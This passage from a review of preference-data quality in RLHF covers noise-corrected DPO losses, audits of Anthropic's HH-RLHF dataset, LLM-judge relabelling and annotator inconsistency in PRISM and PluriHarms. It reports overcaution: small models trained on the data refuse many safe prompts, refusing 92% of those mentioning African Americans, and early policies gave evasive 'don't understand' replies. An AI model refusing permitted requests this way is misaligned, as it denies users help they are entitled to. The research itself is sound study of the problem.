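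The correction makes the effects of wrong labels cancel on average without identifying which labels are wrong, and individual labels now change the loss by larger amounts. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data for the same guarantee. This is the same factor as in the table, so the correction removes the shrinkage but cannot restore the lost information.

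To test the method, they had GPT-2 continue film reviews so that they came out positive, with a separate sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear winner and flipped 40% of the labels:

| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, label smoothing | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
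| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The numbers are average rewards. Label smoothing, an older remedy, trains the model to treat each label as, say, 90% certain. It helped methods with a separate reward model, as Wang and colleagues also found, but made DPO worse.

The flip rate in Anthropic's data is unknown, so the researchers tried values of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and kept 10% because it gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the corrected loss improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. This benefit was much smaller than in the film-review test, where the assumptions held exactly.

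Choosing the wrong rate can be costly. For the pair with a true rate of 0.9 and an observed rate of 0.74, the corrected loss leads to an estimate of

(0.74 − assumed e) / (1 − 2 × assumed e)

It is safer to guess the flip rate too low than too high. Assuming 20% gives the correct probability, 0.90. Assuming 10% gives 0.80, which is still better than the uncorrected 0.74. But assuming 30% gives 1.10, which cannot be a probability. The loss then has no minimum, and training keeps widening the gap between the two answers until something else stops it.

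Uneven errors cause the same problem even if the average flip rate is right. The correction is too strong for easy pairs, which have few flips, and too weak for hard ones. If a confident tone has lowered the observed preference for the better response to 0.42, correcting for 20% flips lowers it further, to 0.37. The method treats the annotators' shared mistake as a true preference weakened by noise, and strengthens it.

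### Larger models and uneven errors

More recent work mostly supports the older results for random errors, including errors that fall mainly on close calls. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) presents another set of corrected losses. The researchers flipped an average of 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data, with flips more likely when a reward model gave the two answers similar scores. They report that their losses still worked well, including in a full RLHF run. The losses also did better than standard DPO in a separate test on a 14-billion-parameter model. In a small check at the 40% flip rate, three people judged 100 examples, and their verdicts were consistent with GPT-5's.

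This extends the evidence to models about 18 times the size of the one Gao, Alon and Metzler trained, though these are still far smaller than the largest systems. It leaves open what happens when errors lean towards a particular style, because flipping close calls more often concentrates errors in those comparisons but does not, by design, favour one kind of answer.

Other researchers have also dropped the assumption of a uniform flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content and builds that estimate into DPO. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more errors. Their method compares each label with those of similar answers and lets training ignore a fixed share of the labels, the ones that fit worst.

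Such methods still depend on an assumption about what an error looks like. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, to estimate the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. The estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%, the highest being for SHP, a collection of human preferences from Stanford. If those 47.8% were random flips, even a perfect reward model could match only about 52% of SHP's held-out labels. Yet Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a reward model that matched about 74%. Either many of the flagged labels are correct, or the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. False alarms seem likely, because Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, and a good answer that lost to a better one may look mislabelled.

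Label errors that follow a learnable pattern are harder to clean automatically. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests in which the errors depended on features of the behaviour being compared, and existing denoising methods had difficulty detecting them. The tests used simulated control and robotics tasks, not language models, so they can't show how much such errors would harm a chatbot's training.

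## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and its audits

Researchers who flip labels on purpose often start with HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. It is named after helpfulness and harmlessness, the two qualities its annotators judged, and contains about 160,000 pairs of answers for training and another 8,552 for testing. Anthropic did much less to check these labels than OpenAI did for its summaries. Because the dataset is public, other researchers have been able to look for the consequences.

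### Two kinds of conversation

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators chatted with language models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two possible answers, picked one and continued the conversation from there.

In the helpfulness task, annotators asked the model for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to make the model behave badly, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The dataset lists the other answer as the chosen, "harmless" one. Annotators also marked how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

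Most of the data came from American workers on Mechanical Turk, and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read some of the workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their subjects, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select workers by how well their labels agreed with each other's. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per task, which rewarded speed.

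### Why Anthropic left "harmful" undefined

Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators follow their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, because they wanted to test a training method rather than define those terms. They expected human feedback to be most useful for qualities that people recognize easily but struggle to turn into rules. They also hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make a large, varied dataset as worthwhile as a smaller one with stricter checks.

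But annotators' mistakes cancel out most directly when many people answer the same question, and in this dataset each annotator labelled answers in their own conversations.

The helpfulness task had fairly detailed guidelines, including instructions never to reward false claims and to be suspicious of web links, because the model had no internet access. In the red-teaming task, annotators attacked the model to find its weaknesses. Their instructions were to elicit obnoxious, offensive and harmful answers, but the guidelines didn't explain what counted as harm.

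Gold items didn't suit this setup, because every conversation was different and the models kept changing. The researchers tried having annotators review one another's conversations instead. Annotators who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because their response pairs were harder to judge. Selecting annotators by agreement would therefore have excluded some who contributed the most useful conversations.

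### Agreement of 63%

The researchers later labelled about 320 of the test pairs themselves and agreed with the annotators on about 63%. They called this poor compared with OpenAI's projects, where agreement was 73% or more. Agreement of 63% corresponds to 76% accuracy if both groups erred equally often and independently. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the annotators' labels on these pairs were wrong.

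The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it had learned only from annotators' labels. One would expect this if many of the annotators' mistakes were random and partly cancelled out in training.

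Other mistakes tended to favor answers that looked better than they were. Despite the guidelines, annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and Bai and colleagues say they hadn't expected annotators to do much fact-checking. In a separate test, the reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time scoring a polished answer with misleading information above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the polished answers gave the number of US presidential electors as 270 (it is 538). Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it was unlike the answers in the training data.

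### What the "harmless" answers contained

The first outside audit came two years later, when Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) published *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 400 of the chosen conversations from the harmlessness data and devised three categories. They then sorted about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of the total:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for reasons of safety, or explained why the request was harmful.
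- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The model did no harm only because it failed. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question or said it didn't understand.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model complied with the request or expressed harmful views, but the other answer was worse.

The sample is large enough that chance could shift these figures by only a point or two. Human judgement is a bigger source of uncertainty. The auditors sorted the conversations themselves and labelled each one only once, so we don't know how often two of them would have agreed. Even so, it seems very unlikely that a second reader would have raised the 12% to a majority.

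They also found that the annotators' prompts covered theft, drugs, racist language, privacy, violence and several other subjects, and that some were hardly attacks at all. One annotator asked whether time flows only forwards, and another asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each request was, so a silly question counts as much as one about a violent crime.

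### How a correct choice can mislead

Chehbouni and colleagues did not dispute the annotators' choices. When both answers are harmful, the instructions required annotators to pick the worse one. The problem starts when someone treats the other answer as an example of good behaviour.

Suppose an annotator asks how to break into a house. One answer gives a detailed plan, and the other suggests trying the back door while the owners are at work. The annotator correctly marks the plan as more harmful, so the dataset lists the second answer as "harmless". Training a model to imitate the chosen answers, a common first step before DPO, then teaches it to give some help with burglary. A reward model learns only that the second answer is better than the first and, with luck, that offering even less help would be better still.

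The model may not learn what a good refusal looks like. Suppose a confused answer and a thoughtful refusal would each beat the detailed plan 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both score two points above the plan, so their scores are equal. Training a policy on those scores would not favor the refusal over the confused answer, which is easier to produce.

A direct comparison between the two could separate them, but the red-teaming task was badly suited to providing one. An annotator asked which was more harmful would probably have had only a weak preference, and the researchers dropped pairs with the weakest preferences.

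Anthropic added to the problem by continuing each conversation from the more harmful answer so that annotators could fully explore the model's weaknesses. After the first turn, the model had usually gone along with the request to some extent. Bai and colleagues say their models therefore never learned what a sophisticated answer looks like later in such a conversation. The researchers had hoped the models would act like a hostage negotiator, who explains why a plan is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it.

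Their early policies instead gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers reduced this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, though traces remained. A later policy replied that it didn't understand the question when they asked how to get rid of homeless people or why liberals are so stupid. These replies closely resemble the failures that made up 44.5% of the audited conversations.

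### Training small models on the data

To find out what models learn from the dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models: GPT-2 Large, Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) and OPT (2.7 billion). These had no extensive safety training, so any refusals probably came from the new data. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied DPO. One version of each model used only the helpfulness data, a second used all the data, and a third left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

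The researchers tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The shares of refusals were:

| Model and prompts | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-2 Large, safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia, unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
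| Pythia, safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT, unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| OPT, safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

The models learned to refuse from the harmlessness data, but they distinguished poorly between safe and unsafe prompts. GPT-2 Large refused about one safe prompt for every two unsafe ones.

The refusal count may include replies that weren't refusals, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model says it doesn't understand. They noticed more replies saying the model didn't understand after training on the full dataset. After that training, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's answers, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone.

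After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused safe prompts about some groups much more often than others. In a second test, the researchers swapped each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. The model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

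The likely explanation is that annotators used the terms in different contexts. "Young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpfulness data, where the chosen answer usually engages with the question, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, where it often doesn't. Leaving out prompts with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for safe prompts about almost all the groups. This result supports the explanation, but leaving out those prompts also removed some of the harmlessness data, which could reduce refusals by itself.

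The three models are tiny by current standards, and a larger model would probably be better at distinguishing a question about a group from an attack on it. But the experiment shows that the dataset can create this association in a model that didn't refuse before.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half of them mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a downside of safety training, often as if it were unavoidable. The two goals do sometimes conflict, because a model can't both explain how to poison someone and refuse to. But refusing a safe question because it mentions Hispanic people makes a model less helpful without preventing any harm. At least part of the supposed trade-off comes from a dataset in which fewer than one in eight "harmless" answers handled the request well.

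### Finding labels that contradict their neighbours

In a more recent audit, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) look for labels that are wrong given the task the annotators were set. Their paper, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, describes a way to find pairs whose labels clash with those of similar conversations.

For each pair, their program retrieves the 15 conversations with the most similar prompts, called its neighbours. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the conversation with both answers and estimates the probability that annotators chose the one on record. It then repeats the estimate 15 times, each time after reading one neighbour and its label. If the probability falls from 60% to 30% after the model reads a neighbour, its natural logarithm falls by 0.69. The program averages these changes in the logarithm over all 15 neighbours, then compares the result with the same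 average for the neighbours.

Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 training pairs with the most extreme scores in either direction, about 5% of the total. A very low score means that the model rated the label as normal until it was given annotators' judgments of similar cases. A very high score usually means that the model rated the label as extremely implausible from the start, and slightly less so once it was given the similar cases.

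Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each flagged pair alongside the neighbour that had lowered its probability most. It was instructed to report an error only if a label was objectively wrong, and not to report close calls. It judged the label wrong in 32.4% of the flagged pairs, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen pairs.

Flagging therefore roughly doubles the chance of finding an error, but two out of three flagged labels are false alarms. It also misses most errors. If 14.9% of all training labels are wrong, there are about 24,000 errors, of which the audit confirmed 3,873 (including errors in the neighbours), or about one in six.

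Scoring the whole training set with this method takes under ten hours on one graphics processor, and the judge then has only 8,500 pairs to read. But a simpler method ranked the errors slightly better with similar resources. It trains a model on the data with DPO for part of a run and picks out the labels the model fits worst. Its disadvantage is that the team has to start training before it can clean the data.

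### Errors in the test set

Song and colleagues also flagged 450 pairs in the test set, and a check with Gemini confirmed 191 wrong labels among those pairs and their neighbours. In one conversation, a user who has been drinking asks whether it's safe to drive. The answer recorded as the better one suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected answer advises against driving if the user feels drunk and suggests a bus or a taxi. If this pair came from the red-teaming task, the annotator may have forgotten that the aim was to pick the worse answer.

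Two more judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, then reviewed the flagged test pairs. All three judges agreed on only 48% of them. They would have agreed on about a third if each had flagged errors at the same rate but at random. This gives an average kappa of about 0.2.

Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to strictness. Gemini found an error in 38% of the cases and Claude in 25%. If they differed only in strictness, Gemini would also have found every error Claude found, and the two would have agreed on 87% of the cases. No two judges agreed on more than 68%, so they must often have disagreed about which labels were wrong, not just about how wrong a label had to be to count as an error.

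All three judges agreed on only 38 errors. Three other models, asked which answer was better, disagreed with the recorded label on 87–95% of these, compared with 35–39% of the whole test set. This supports the judges' verdict in the clearest cases, but language models may share preferences that people don't, and no person rechecked the labels. The judge's instructions also gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of a guideline to apply, while Anthropic had collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Some of the "errors" could therefore be correct labels under the original instructions.

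### Retraining on repaired labels

Song and colleagues next trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the training data. They measured how often each model favoured the better answer in the test set after correcting or removing its confirmed errors. The last column covers the 142 test pairs whose labels they had reversed:

| Training data | Pairs | Corrected test set | Reversed labels only |
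|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160,490 | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without a judge | 152,146 | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Confirmed errors reversed, or deleted if both answers were bad | 159,516 | 69.8% | 70.4% |

The best overall gain was about 0.6 percentage points, or 50 of the 8,486 test pairs. On the original test labels it was 0.5 points. The gain was up to 3.5 points on the reversed labels and up to 3.1 points on the 97 reversals that at least two judges supported. These larger gains are weak evidence because 3.5 points is only five of 142 pairs and the table compares single training runs.

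A repeat with five runs on repaired data and five on the original is more convincing. All ten runs continued from the same partly trained model. Every run on repaired data did better on the reversed labels than every run on the original data, with an average gain of 3.6 points. Over the whole corrected test set, the average gain was only 0.15 points. Repairing the labels seems to help with the kind of pair that annotators got wrong, but makes almost no difference elsewhere.

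One reason is that the errors had little effect on the model. After training on the original data, it favoured the recorded answer in 71% of a sample of clean training pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors. Although those wrong labels were in its training data, the rest of the data outweighed them.

By the middle of training, the confirmed errors also pushed the model's parameters in much more similar directions than clean pairs did. The errors may share a bias, or they may only have all opposed what the model had learned from the rest of the data.

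### Estimates from 10% to 39%

Researchers have put very different numbers on the dataset's errors, partly because they count different things:

| Source | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | The uniform flip rate that gave the best accuracy on held-out labels | 10% |
| Song and colleagues | A label that Gemini considers objectively wrong, in random samples | 15–20% |
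| Wang and colleagues | A pair in which ten reward models, on average, prefer the rejected answer | about 25% |
| Song and colleagues | A test pair in which a language model prefers the rejected answer | 35–39% |
| Bai and colleagues | A pair in which an annotator and a researcher choose differently | about 37% |
| Pan and colleagues | An answer whose label the program Cleanlab doubts | 39% |

Chowdhury and colleagues chose the 10% rate as a setting for their training method without inspecting any labels, and a lower rate than any they tried might have worked better.

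At the other end, the 39% comes from Pan and colleagues' study of optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions. They scored each answer separately, so Cleanlab may also have flagged harmful answers that annotators chose only because the alternative was worse. Such answers made up 43.7% of the chosen answers in the harmlessness audit. Cleanlab may have correctly flagged them as bad even though the annotators made the right choice.

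The 37% also includes close calls and pairs that the researchers themselves got wrong. Anthropic's final reward model matched 74% of the held-out labels in the earliest part of the data, so at most 26% of the labels in that part could be random errors. There could also be additional errors that follow a learnable pattern.

These figures don't support a precise estimate, but 15% to 25% seems a plausible range for clear mistakes. Close calls and different standards seem to account for much of the remaining disagreement. None of the estimates comes from comparing the labels with answers that several careful people had discussed and agreed on.

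### Small on average, larger in places

On average, the errors seem to do little harm. Cleaning the data barely improved accuracy. Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75% on the same set in another team's test. Bai and colleagues say they got their results without sophisticated quality control. These findings are unsurprising, because random label flips shrink the gaps between scores but rarely reverse them.

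The cleaning probably removed only about a sixth of the wrong labels, so the retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks. A more thorough cleaning might help more, though the remaining errors may be less obvious.

Averages can also hide serious failures. Suppose 1% of test pairs mention a particular group, and a model's accuracy on those pairs falls from 70% to 20%, which is worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy drops by only half a percentage point, about as much as Song and colleagues gained from their cleaning.

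The refusals in GPT-2 Large were concentrated in this way, and correcting flipped labels would probably not have prevented them, because most of the labels behind them may be correct. The refusals came from the prompts annotators wrote, the answers they had to choose between and the question they were given. If an annotator preferred nonsense to a bomb recipe, an audit only for wrong labels would rightly accept the pair, since the label is correct.

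HH-RLHF is therefore probably good enough for comparing training methods that differ by more than about a point, but it is a poor basis for deciding how a chatbot should treat sensitive questions. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend handling harms such as privacy leaks and prejudice separately, with the relevant expertise for each. Bai and colleagues recommend having annotators choose the best answer even when trying to provoke bad ones. Anthropic had tried something similar early on, asking annotators to choose the less harmful answer, but some got confused and recorded the wrong choice. Guidelines for the revised task would have to explain why annotators should try to provoke bad answers and then choose the best one.

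## Annotators who contradict themselves: PRISM and PluriHarms

Anthropic's dataset records a single choice by one person for each pair of answers, so no audit of it can show whether that person would have made the same choice an hour later. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that survey respondents who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

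Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that something similar happens in RLHF. They think developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them. To test this, they needed data in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. Few preference datasets contain such repeats, but they found two they could use.

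### Two datasets of ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models in late 2023, partly about their values and about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

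The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings of prompts, with no model answers. Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people in the US to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. To get borderline cases, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150, mostly from the middle of the range, with at most two versions of the same original.

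### Counting contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two prompts were at least 15 points apart.

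By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent, but neither figure measures how often annotators contradicted themselves.

Almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, annotators may have given different scores to different answers, as the task required. The paper doesn't report how many of the consistent pairs had identical answers, so readers can't calculate how often people contradicted themselves. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold on a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent. Most of those pairs were probably different answers to the same prompt.

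The PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One of the researchers judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt should be rated more harmful. In one of those four, for example, the first prompt asked how a named school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Of the 240 inconsistencies, 106 were gaps of more than 15 points in the direction the researcher expected. Without them, the inconsistent share falls to about 20%.

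The result also depends on the 15-point threshold. In a wider set of PluriHarms pairs, 37% had a gap of at least 15 points, but only 15% had a gap of at least two standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated separately for each annotator.

Both datasets also record scores, while RLHF mostly uses choices. An annotator who scores two answers 60 and 70 today, then 80 and 90 tomorrow, has raised both scores by 20 points but still prefers the second answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings because it demands more thought than a simple choice.

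### Four kinds of response

A changed score can have several causes, and Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds:

| Kind | What happens | Test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Repeat the item later and see whether the score changes for no apparent reason | Leave the label out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Ask more specific questions and interpret the label with caution |
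| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the item or the scale, or reacts to the order of items | Change the order and look for illogical scores | Repair the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, even if not yet a firm one | Check that the score survives repetition and rewording and fits related answers | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

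In psychology's classic example of a constructed preference, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

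In one case classed as a non-attitude, the user wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100. In a case classed as a constructed preference, an annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. In a case classed as an artifact, the model only repeated the user's question. The annotator gave this answer a 1, which makes sense, and a 47, which suggests that they hadn't read it.

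The classifications are partly circular. The researchers called a case a non-attitude if they thought nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

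Some of the repeats may also have appeared side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as ratings from different occasions, but after the opening turn PRISM showed two answers from the same model, which could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, apparently from a later turn because the user thanks the model for investment advice, the two identical replies received 100 and 50. A person who saw the same text twice may have assumed the task was to pick one. If the slider started in the middle, the person may also have moved it for only one of them. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50.

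Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these tests can't show whether annotators interpret a term the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can be consistent, so repeating items won't reveal the difference. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, which allowed the same problem. An annotator who always prefers the longer answer would also pass a repetition test.

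### The same request in different words

The three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms are a cleaner test of wording. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by no more than 15 points in about 71% of cases, but by more than 30 points in 17%. In one pair, both prompts asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power by interfering with its boron controls and safety systems. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0.

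The averages reveal something that the individual gaps don't:

| Pair | Differed by more than 30 points | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a reactor | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on both pairs. On the question about the app, their changes cancelled out, as random errors do. On the one about the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and asking more people wouldn't remove that difference.

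This is an error only if the two reactor prompts mean the same thing. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximizing power output, which could sound more like ordinary engineering. A second person's judgment would have helped. The researchers also ran a survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts.

### Why consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings

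Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent annotators also lean in a particular direction. For this they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

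A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random. Most annotators averaged below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad ones.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared view, the two halves should have had about the same average. A team that removes inconsistent annotators therefore also raises the average harm rating in its dataset.

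The researchers report that removing them reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives a smaller effect. There, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

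Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, so verdicts were easier to reverse than they would be in ordinary data. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if half of the annotators were removed at random, which would be a natural comparison.

There is a more basic problem with the ratio. The prompts within a theme differ in harmfulness by design, so a person who distinguishes carefully between them can look inconsistent. Suppose two annotators each rate five questions about guns, from background checks to smuggling, and five everyday questions:

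| Annotator | Gun questions | Everyday questions | Ratio for guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70, 80, 85, 90, 100 | 10, 10, 15, 20, 20 | 0.09 |
| Permissive | 0, 10, 20, 60, 100 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10 | 1.57 |

Both annotators rank the gun questions in the same sensible order, and neither contradicts themselves. The cautious annotator scores as highly consistent because they give anything about guns a high rating. The permissive one seems to do worse than random. A filter based on this ratio would remove the permissive annotator and raise the average, even though neither had made a mistake.

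This could explain much of the 13-point difference, though it may not explain all of it. The finding is solid evidence that this filter changes the result, but it doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are closer to what people really think.

### Careful annotators who disagree

A label that differs from other people's may still record a firm preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair of answers, four in MultiPref and three to five in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. After excluding pairs on which every annotator had little or no preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

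The researchers read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and identified ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 from each to test whether they agreed on the causes, and kappa was just under 0.6. The most common cause was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. About a fifth of the disagreements came from prompts that could be read in more than one way. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

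So most of these disagreements had a sensible explanation. This doesn't quite prove that the annotators held stable views, because each person judged each pair only once. Someone who chose the long necklace answer but would have chosen the short one the next day looks the same in the data as someone who always prefers long answers.

PluriHarms offers better evidence that individual differences last, at least within one session. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict their ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. If differences between people were only noise, a person's own ratings should not have been a better guide than the group's average.

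Some of the gain probably comes from learning how strict a person is in general, which is shallower than learning their values, but differences in strictness are still real and predictable. Demographic and psychological traits were much less informative, explaining only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included.

Ordinary reward models handle disagreement between annotators badly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. When no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some the other, it still scored them 1.34 points apart. A policy trained with this model gets almost as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everybody likes.

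Training on every annotator's label instead of the aggregate didn't solve this by itself, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. An answer that everybody finds decent and one that people either love or hate can then have the same average but different spreads. Their models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wulczyn and colleagues had kept some of this information more simply, by training on the share of votes.

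A developer still has to decide what to do with a disputed pair. The trained model could ask the user which kind of answer they want, or follow a fixed rule for sensitive requests. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to penalize such behaviour, because they pick a winner even when people disagree.

### The case for a richer noise model

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statisticians already have tools for handling annotators who contradict themselves. A model can estimate each annotator's reliability, as Dawid and Skene's does, and each item's difficulty, and could then treat self-contradiction as another source of noise.

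For non-attitudes, this is largely right. A person with no preference between two answers picks at random, so they choose the better one half the time. If 20% of labels are non-attitudes, the effect is the same as flipping 10% of labels at random, and a team can make up for that by collecting about 1.6 times as many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on.

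But the model can only separate these cases if the data do. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose B. At least three situations would produce this split, and they differ in how often a person who sees the pair again, having forgotten it, makes the same choice:

| What lies behind the 60–40 split | Same choice twice |
|---|---|
| Everybody leans slightly towards A | 52% |
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 100% |
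| 20% firmly prefer A and the rest don't care | 60% |

With one label from each person, no model, however elaborate, can distinguish the three cases. But they call for different answers, because choosing A disappoints four people in ten in the second case and nobody in the third.

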